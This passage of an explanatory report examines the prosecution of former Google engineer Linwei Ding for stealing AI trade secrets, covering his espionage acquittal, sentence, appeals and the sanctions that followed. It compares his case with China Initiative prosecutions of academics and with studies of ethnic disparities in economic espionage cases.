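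The dates supported the theft counts, since the uploads coincided with Ding's talks with Rongshu and later with investors. Chhabria put off deciding whether prosecutors had also proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government.

### The espionage counts

For espionage, the documents and the dealings with the state fell in different periods.

| Period | What Ding did with the documents | Dealings with the Chinese state |
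|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Uploaded the charged documents to his personal account | None that prosecutors tied to the uploads |
| September to November 2023 | No charged theft | Sought money from a state-owned company; agreed to apply for government projects with a university institute; cited state AI policy to his staff |
| December 2023 | Downloaded the same documents to his own computer | Applied to a government talent programme; planned sales to government agencies |

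Prosecutors tried to close the gap by arguing that Ding had formed the intent earlier and that the crime had continued until later. At a hearing in May 2026, Assistant U.S. Attorney Casey Boome said it would be "remarkable" to find that no rational juror could think Ding had already planned what he went on to do. Chhabria called that "too great a leap", Courthouse News reported. In June, Boome argued that a jury could date the plan to partner with state bodies as far back as May 2022. Chhabria replied that it was a "real stretch" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

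Boome's argument had some basis, since juries often infer what someone intended from what they did later. But Ding may instead have copied the documents for a private start-up, failed to raise money from private investors in April, and only then turned to the state. That explanation fits the evidence at least as well, and a jury with no good reason to rule it out cannot find the earlier intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

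The argument about the later end of the gap relied on the December download. By then Ding was applying to the talent programme and planning sales to government agencies, so if the download was a theft, the theft and the intent would coincide. The statute lists downloading, but Chhabria didn't see how "moving the stuff he already stole to a different medium" could be theft. He accepted that each upload could be a separate crime because Ding took different information each time, but in December Ding took nothing new from Google.

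The government's account of the download changed between the hearings. In May, prosecutor Roland Chang described the uploads and downloads as "two separate instances of the same crime". In June, Chhabria said Ding had completed the crime in April and asked how the December download could be the same crime. Chang's colleague Molly Priedeman replied that the uploads and the download were "different means of committing the same crime" and part of a continuing course of conduct. This second account would have helped the government more, because if the theft was still under way in December, Ding could have formed the required intent that autumn, before the theft ended.

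But prosecutors had told the jury that the theft was the uploads of 2022 and 2023, and had not told them that the December download was a theft. So even if the download could legally count, the jury had not convicted Ding on that basis. Fondo said the government "could have cured it with a few sentences" at trial but could not change its case afterwards.

On August 20, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, and not only because of the dates. He wrote, in a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the government. At most, he wrote, Ding had by late 2023 "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

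According to Law360, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, conclude that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of economic espionage. Ding's ineptitude probably mattered because the government's argument depended on a long-standing plan. It is hard to believe that someone who could barely organise his own company had been working towards state partnerships since May 2022.

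Under Chhabria's 2025 ruling, a thief can commit economic espionage without instructions from a government or any contact with one, provided he intends or knows that the theft will benefit that government. Prosecutors therefore did not have to prove that Ding "was working for China", although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* summarises the August decision as a finding that they never proved it. That decision left the 2025 reading in place, and prosecutors with better evidence could use the same theory against someone else. In Ding's case, a message from 2022 in which he discussed selling the technology to a state-owned company might have changed the result.

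The two rulings are a little hard to reconcile. In 2025 Chhabria accepted that a plan to provide services to government bodies could support the charge, but in 2026 he gave little weight to a plan to make money from such bodies. A government agency that pays for a good computing platform also benefits from it. Prosecutors could argue this on appeal, but they would still have to address the dates.

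### The Pangang case

An older case from the same federal court had much stronger evidence of a link to the state. Walter Liew, a California engineer, obtained DuPont's secret process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Prosecutors alleged that between 1998 and 2011 he signed contracts worth about $28 million to supply the technology to companies in the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise. The state-owned customer was thus involved during the scheme itself. A jury convicted Liew in 2014, and he received 15 years in prison.

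The case against Pangang itself ended differently. Prosecutors charged the group in 2012, the first time they used the Economic Espionage Act against a company owned by the Chinese government. They then spent more than a decade disputing how to serve a summons on it and whether it had sovereign immunity. The trial began on July 7, 2026. Six days later, between Chhabria's two orders in the Ding case, the Justice Department dropped the charges with prejudice, which means it cannot bring them again.

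The department gave no reason for ending the Pangang case. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, a law firm's commentary, points to the difficulty of proving decades-old conduct that spanned several countries, but this is the firm's inference. The same US Attorney's office prosecuted Ding, but there is no evidence that either case influenced the other. Pangang had lost its main immunity arguments on appeal, and prosecutors can still cite those rulings in later cases against state-owned companies.

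### The sentence

Ding faced up to 10 years on each of the seven theft counts, but federal judges rarely impose anything near the combined maximum. They must first calculate a range of months under the sentencing guidelines, though they do not have to follow it. The range rises with the financial loss the thief caused or intended.

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that they put the proper sentencing range at zero to six months, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show Ding intended any. They cited Chhabria's own finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going. The start-up's weakness had already helped him on the espionage counts.

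On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The prison term is about twice the top of the defence's proposed range, so Chhabria either rejected the defence's calculation or chose to go above it. The restitution suggests he accepted that the theft had cost Google money.

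The sentence may have been set a day short of a year because of immigration law. Ding is a Chinese national, and a theft sentence of at least one year can count as an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation very hard to avoid. The missing day was probably not meant to release him sooner. Federal prisoners earn good-conduct credit only on sentences longer than a year, so he could have served less time on a sentence of a year and a day.

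Two earlier cases from the same court also involved engineers at large technology companies. Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of files from Google's self-driving car programme in 2016 as he prepared to leave, and he later worked for Uber. Xiaolang Zhang took confidential files from Apple's car project before a planned move to a Chinese carmaker. Each pleaded guilty to one count of theft.

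| | Linwei Ding | Anthony Levandowski | Xiaolang Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentenced | September 2026 | August 2020 | February 2024 |
| Convicted of | Seven counts, by a jury | One count, by plea | One count, by plea |
| Prison | 12 months less a day | 18 months | 120 days |
| Supervised release | 2 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Fine | $2,500 | $95,000 | None |
| Restitution | Nearly $190,000 | $756,499 | $146,984 |

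Levandowski admitted a count that concerned a single document, a weekly progress report. But he also admitted that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million, so prosecutors did not have to argue over the loss as they did with Ding. The sentencing judge, William Alsup, called his wider conduct "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Alsup let him delay going to prison because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

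Zhang's sentence was short partly because he helped the government. The judge granted a prosecution motion for a reduction under the guideline for defendants who assist investigators, according to the court minutes in *United States v. Xiaolang Zhang* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). The judge then reduced the sentence further.

Ding's sentence does not look unusually light compared with these two, although he went to trial and the jury convicted him on more counts. It does look light compared with the 46 months Chenguang Gong received in Los Angeles for one count involving missile-detection sensors.

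### The two appeals

Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Both appeals go to the Ninth Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled on either.

The Constitution's ban on trying someone twice for the same crime usually prevents prosecutors from appealing an acquittal. They can appeal this one because the jury had already convicted Ding, so the Ninth Circuit could restore the verdict without another trial. If it does, Ding would probably face a new sentencing that includes the 15-year counts.

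The Next Web describes the standard for such an appeal as demanding, but part of it helps the government. The appeals court will consider the question afresh and read the evidence in the light most favourable to the jury's verdict. The judges could decide that inferring Ding's earlier intent from his later conduct was a matter for the jury. The argument about the December download is harder to revive, because the government also has to explain why it didn't present the download to the jury as a theft.

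### Sanctions without a conviction

On October 19, 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the company behind the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, and on three investment funds linked to MiraclePlus. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which allows sanctions over significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the department had first used the Act in February, against a Russian broker of hacking tools.

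Neither of Ding's indictments charged any of the five firms, and the Act does not require a conviction. The State Department made the decision without a jury or proof beyond a reasonable doubt. It also did not have to show that the Chinese government stood to benefit, so the espionage acquittal did not prevent the decision. It found that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets on or after January 5, 2023, the day the Act became law. Ding's first uploads, in 2022, are too early to count, but those in the spring of 2023 fall within the period. For MiraclePlus, the department cited the incubator's investment in Zhisuan.

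OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a Treasury Department notice, blocks any property the funds have under US jurisdiction and prohibits transactions with them, except for importing goods. It also bars Americans from buying significant amounts of their equity or debt. The Treasury issued a licence that allows existing business with some of the sanctioned firms to wind down.

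China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. It promised "necessary measures" in response but did not specify them.

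## How do these cases compare with the prosecutions of academics?

Prosecutors accused Ding of taking Google's trade secrets. The four best-known academics prosecuted under the China Initiative, Gang Chen, Anming Hu, Franklin Tao and Charles Lieber, were accused of hiding Chinese posts or money from universities, funding agencies or the tax authorities, rather than of taking anything. Only Lieber, the only one of the four who is not of Chinese origin, still has a conviction.

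| Defendant | Charges | Main evidence | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang Chen, MIT | Wire fraud, a false statement, an unreported foreign bank account | Chinese advisory roles missing from an Energy Department grant application | Prosecutors dropped all charges in January 2022 |
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee | Three counts of wire fraud, three of false statements | An undeclared post at Beijing University of Technology while he worked on NASA grants | Hung jury in June 2021; judge acquitted him on all counts that September |
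| Franklin Tao, University of Kansas | Wire fraud and false statements | An undeclared post at Fuzhou University while he held federal grants | Jury convicted on four counts in April 2022; judge overturned three; appeals court overturned the last in July 2024 |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard | Two counts each of false statements, false tax returns and unreported foreign bank accounts | A paid talent-programme contract with Wuhan University of Technology; his admissions to the FBI | Jury convicted on all six counts in December 2021; two days already served, six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine |

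Prosecutors charged Chen with leaving connections to Chinese research institutions off his grant applications, as AAJA Voices' *It won't take long until it's my turn* recounts. They dropped the case before trial, after Energy Department officials told them that the omissions would not have changed the funding decision. By then the arrest had closed his laboratory and broken up his research group. The judge in Hu's case found no evidence that he had meant to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. Lieber was convicted because prosecutors could show that he had lied about money. The jury watched a recording in which he told FBI agents about cash he had brought home from China, and it reached its verdict in under three hours, about as long as Ding's jury took.

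### Theft, disclosure and the Chinese state

The charges against the academics concerned false or incomplete disclosures. For a false-statement charge, prosecutors had to show that the statement was material, meaning that it could influence a decision by the agency concerned. For wire fraud, they had to show a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. Trade-secret theft requires neither, and Google clearly valued the files in the Ding case.

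Theft charges were rare in the academic cases. By late 2021 the Justice Department had indicted about 20 academics based in the United States under the Initiative, but had charged only one of them with stealing secrets, according to The Wire China, which cites an investigation by MIT Technology Review. Kim (2021), in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, explains that academics publish their findings and so have few secrets to steal. Only 3 percent of the Economic Espionage Act cases in that study alleged thefts from academic or government research institutions. This may be changing, as Rowe (2023), in *Academic Economic Espionage?*, sees the law and the incentives around universities moving towards treating more academic research as proprietary.

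Links to the Chinese state were better documented in the academic cases than in Ding's. Hu, Tao and Lieber all had dealings with public universities in China, and Lieber had a signed contract. But holding a post at a Chinese university is legal, so prosecutors had to prove that the researcher had criminally concealed it. In Ding's case, they had evidence of theft but not of a state connection at the time he committed it.

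### Tao and Ding

Tao's case is the closest parallel, because a judge also threw out the most serious counts against him after a guilty verdict. The jury convicted him of three counts of wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and one count of making a false statement, which carries up to five. In September 2022 Judge Julie Robinson overturned the fraud convictions, finding that Tao had done the research the agencies funded and the work Kansas paid him for, so the evidence did not show that he had deceived anyone out of money or property. She left the false-statement conviction in place and sentenced him in January 2023 to time served.

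Robinson and Chhabria applied the same test for acquittal, and each found an element of the most serious crime missing. In Tao's case the missing element was property, and in Ding's it was intent, at the time of the theft, to benefit a foreign government.

Tao's remaining count depended on an omission from a form he had submitted to his university, the same omission behind the fraud counts. The Tenth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Kansas, overturned that conviction by two votes to one. It found that the omission was not material because the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation had no funding decision before them that the form could have influenced. Ding's remaining counts rest instead on the copying itself, which his own lawyers conceded.

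Ding's theft convictions are not final either, because his appeal is pending. Tao's last conviction was overturned almost two years after the trial judge upheld it. To match Tao's result, Ding would have to persuade the Ninth Circuit that the evidence failed to prove an essential element of theft, for instance that any of the documents was a trade secret. That looks much harder than showing, as Tao did, that a university form could not have affected a grant.

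### Two counts of the defendants

Four professors are too few to show whether prosecutors treated people of Chinese origin differently. Two larger datasets help, though they count different things.

MIT Technology Review built its database of China Initiative cases in 2021, when the Justice Department had no public definition of what belonged in the programme. The reporters started with the department's press releases and compared them with the matching court files, which sometimes differed. They then added cases that officials had acknowledged but not listed, such as Chen's, as one of the reporters explained in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021). The database held 77 cases. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted.

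Neither figure is a reliable measure of bias. The department chose which cases to call China Initiative cases, and a programme about China will tend to include defendants with Chinese ties. The conviction figure was low partly because some cases were still pending and some defendants were abroad, beyond the reach of American courts. The database is better evidence of the kinds of cases the programme pursued, including those against academics who were not accused of stealing.

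Kim's study avoids the problem of the label by covering every available prosecution under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2020, whatever the country involved. It includes 190 cases and 276 defendants. Kim, a lawyer, led the research jointly with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. Court records rarely state a defendant's race, so the researchers inferred it from names.

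| Kim's findings, 1996–2020 | Chinese descent | Western names |
|---|---|---|
| Never convicted, or convicted only of false statements or similar offences | 25% | 11% |
| Sent to prison, among those convicted | 80% | About half |
| Average sentence | 27 months | 12 months |
| Denied bail | 8.2% | 1.6% |
| Summoned to court instead of arrested | 22% | 62% |
| Charges announced in a press release | 83% | 51% |

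People of Chinese descent made up 16 percent of defendants until 2008 and a majority from 2009, so the change came long before the Initiative. Their share was highest for economic espionage under section 1831, at 81 percent of the 31 defendants.

Kim describes the people in the table's first row as possibly innocent or falsely accused. That reading is generous, because prosecutors sometimes drop a case after a judge excludes key evidence. Kim also could not control for the severity of the crimes, so the longer sentences may partly reflect more valuable secrets. The outcome figures exclude 17 people, nearly all of Chinese descent, who were abroad when prosecutors publicly charged them.

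The first row is still the most informative. If prosecutors demand equally strong evidence against everyone, their weakest cases should fail about equally often in each group. A higher failure rate in one group suggests that they accept weaker evidence against it. Economists call this an outcome test. *Red Scare?*, a second study of Economic Espionage Act cases, applied it to prosecutions up to June 2021. Defendants with Chinese names were more likely to be acquitted or have their cases dismissed, and were found guilty on fewer counts, although they faced harsher indictments on average. The pattern held when the study included only arguably marginal cases.

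Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, disputes the method and data of an earlier version of Kim's study and argues that the key variable is nationality, not ethnicity. Nationality could explain much about who is prosecuted, since 44 percent of Kim's defendants of Chinese descent were Chinese nationals. It explains less about the failed cases, since 31 percent of the defendants of Chinese descent whom Kim coded as American citizens were possibly falsely accused, a higher share than among all defendants of Chinese descent. However, this coding is weak because Kim presumed that anyone not identified as a foreigner was a citizen.

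Both datasets stop before the Initiative ended, so they can't show whether the later cases differ. The Strike Force's first-year figures sort cases by the country involved, which says little about the defendants' ethnicity. Ding's case fits the old pattern in that the department publicized it heavily, with public comments from the attorney general and the FBI director. His sentence doesn't fit, since it is just under the average for defendants with Western names and less than half the average for those of Chinese descent. Kim's method would also record him only as convicted of theft, omitting that half the counts against him failed.

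### Whether the new cases are free of the old bias

At a hearing in Ding's case in April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, Law360 reported. He also indicated that he would probably let the espionage charges go ahead, so he evidently did not think this suspicion was a legal reason to dismiss them.

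The suspicion is more convincing for the espionage counts than for the theft counts. Prosecutors charge engineers with theft even when no foreign country is involved, as they did with Anthony Levandowski, who took Google's files and went to work for Uber. In Kim's study, 42 percent of the defendants allegedly stole for an American person or business. Prosecutors seem much less likely to add seven espionage counts because a start-up founder had pitched to public universities in, say, Canada. The newer case against three Iranian engineers doesn't resolve the question, since the Strike Force was also set up to watch Iran.

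Chhabria's remark was also about a country, not an ethnicity. The government may lawfully prioritize thefts that would help a strategic rival, but it may not choose defendants by ancestry. Under the lawful policy, it would pursue an engineer of any background who took Google's files to Beijing. It is hard for outsiders to tell which basis the government is using when most of the people who move between American and Chinese technology companies are of Chinese origin.

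At the trial in January 2026, prosecutors tried to keep Ding's nationality out of the case. "It is not a crime to want to help China succeed," Casey Boome told the jury in his opening statement, The Wire China reported. He said that starting a business in China was not a crime either, but building one on stolen technology was. That accurately describes the theft counts. It fits the espionage counts less well, because they required the jury to decide whom Ding had wanted to help. Boome went on to say that Ding stole partly to help government-controlled organisations in China meet their AI goals.

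After the verdict, Ding's lawyers claimed that prosecutors had removed prospective jurors because they were of Chinese descent. Under the Supreme Court's rule in *Batson v. Kentucky*, once the defence has made an initial case of discrimination, prosecutors must give a reason unrelated to race, and the judge then decides whether it is genuine. In June 2026 Judge Chhabria found the reasons credible and race-neutral, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026). The ruling carries some weight because he had voiced his own suspicions about the prosecution, but it addresses only jury selection, not why the government chose to charge Ding.

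A defendant can challenge that choice by claiming selective prosecution, but such claims almost never succeed. He must show that prosecutors acted with a discriminatory purpose and that they spared people of another race who had done much the same thing. Haoyang Yu, a chip designer in Massachusetts, argued on appeal that prosecutors would have treated someone who was not ethnically Chinese far less harshly. They had charged him with offences that included trade-secret theft, wire fraud, illegal exports to Taiwan and visa fraud, but the jury convicted him only of possessing a stolen trade secret. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Massachusetts, upheld the conviction.

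The main criticism of the disclosure cases, that the government was treating paperwork problems as crimes, doesn't apply to the newer theft cases. But the theft cases still raise the question of how prosecutors choose whom to charge, since they might have left even a guilty engineer to a civil lawsuit if his new employer had been in the United States.

### Fear and departure among scientists

The best-known evidence of the Initiative's effect on researchers comes from *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), published in *PNAS* in 2023. The study surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid of conducting research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent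 wanted to avoid applying for more.

The survey used a convenience sample and was run for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group formed in response to Chen's arrest. People who felt strongly about the Initiative may have been more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the likely biases would exaggerate the Initiative's effect, though two similar surveys gave consistent results. The survey's measure of leaving is also imprecise, since having "thought about" it could mean either a passing thought or considering a job offer.

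Asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent selected "US government investigations into Chinese-origin researchers", but 65 percent selected anti-Asian hate and violence, which no change in prosecution policy would remove. Of the 445 who intended to avoid federal grants, 84 percent said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. That fear is specifically about disclosure cases, so Olsen's limits on those cases might ease it. A prosecution like Ding's gives a professor little reason to worry about a grant form.

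Some researchers did leave. Xie and colleagues traced moves through the institutional addresses on more than 2.3 million scientific papers. Returns to China had been climbing since well before the Initiative began, and by 2018 they were already three to five times the level of 2005–2010. They then rose faster, reaching five to six times that level by 2021 in most fields outside the life sciences. The acceleration is consistent with the Initiative pushing people out, but China was also spending heavily to attract them, and the pandemic began in the middle of the period. Very few researchers returned compared with the number who stayed.

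Investigations could also harm research without driving scientists abroad. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined inquiries by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, into scientists' foreign ties. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences afterwards, and their work had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study said the investigations had harmed their research, and two had lost their funding for several years.

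Newer figures cover years after the Initiative ended but are weaker evidence of its effects. A Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars counted 1,409 ethnically Chinese scientists who moved to China from anywhere overseas in 2022, up from 31 in 2004, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*. Times Higher Education's *'Very difficult moment' prompts flight of US scientists to China* (2025) cites a CNN count of at least 85 scientists working in the United States who joined Chinese institutions full-time between the start of 2024 and November 2025, more than half of them in 2025. By then the White House was cutting research budgets and increasing its scrutiny of foreign talent, so these departures can't be attributed solely to the Initiative, which had closed in 2022.

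Most of this research concerns universities, and the survey covered only people at universities. One study of departures, described by The Washington Times (2022), also included scientists who dropped a corporate affiliation, but it found them through academic papers and its figures end in 2021. An engineer like Ding, who worked on internal software, would probably not appear in such data.

The evidence closest to the AI industry points the other way. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. These figures show only where an elite group works, and some may be staying despite being afraid. They also leave out people who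 never came to the United States. The paper, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, cites limited data suggesting that more of China's talented AI researchers now stay in China from the start.
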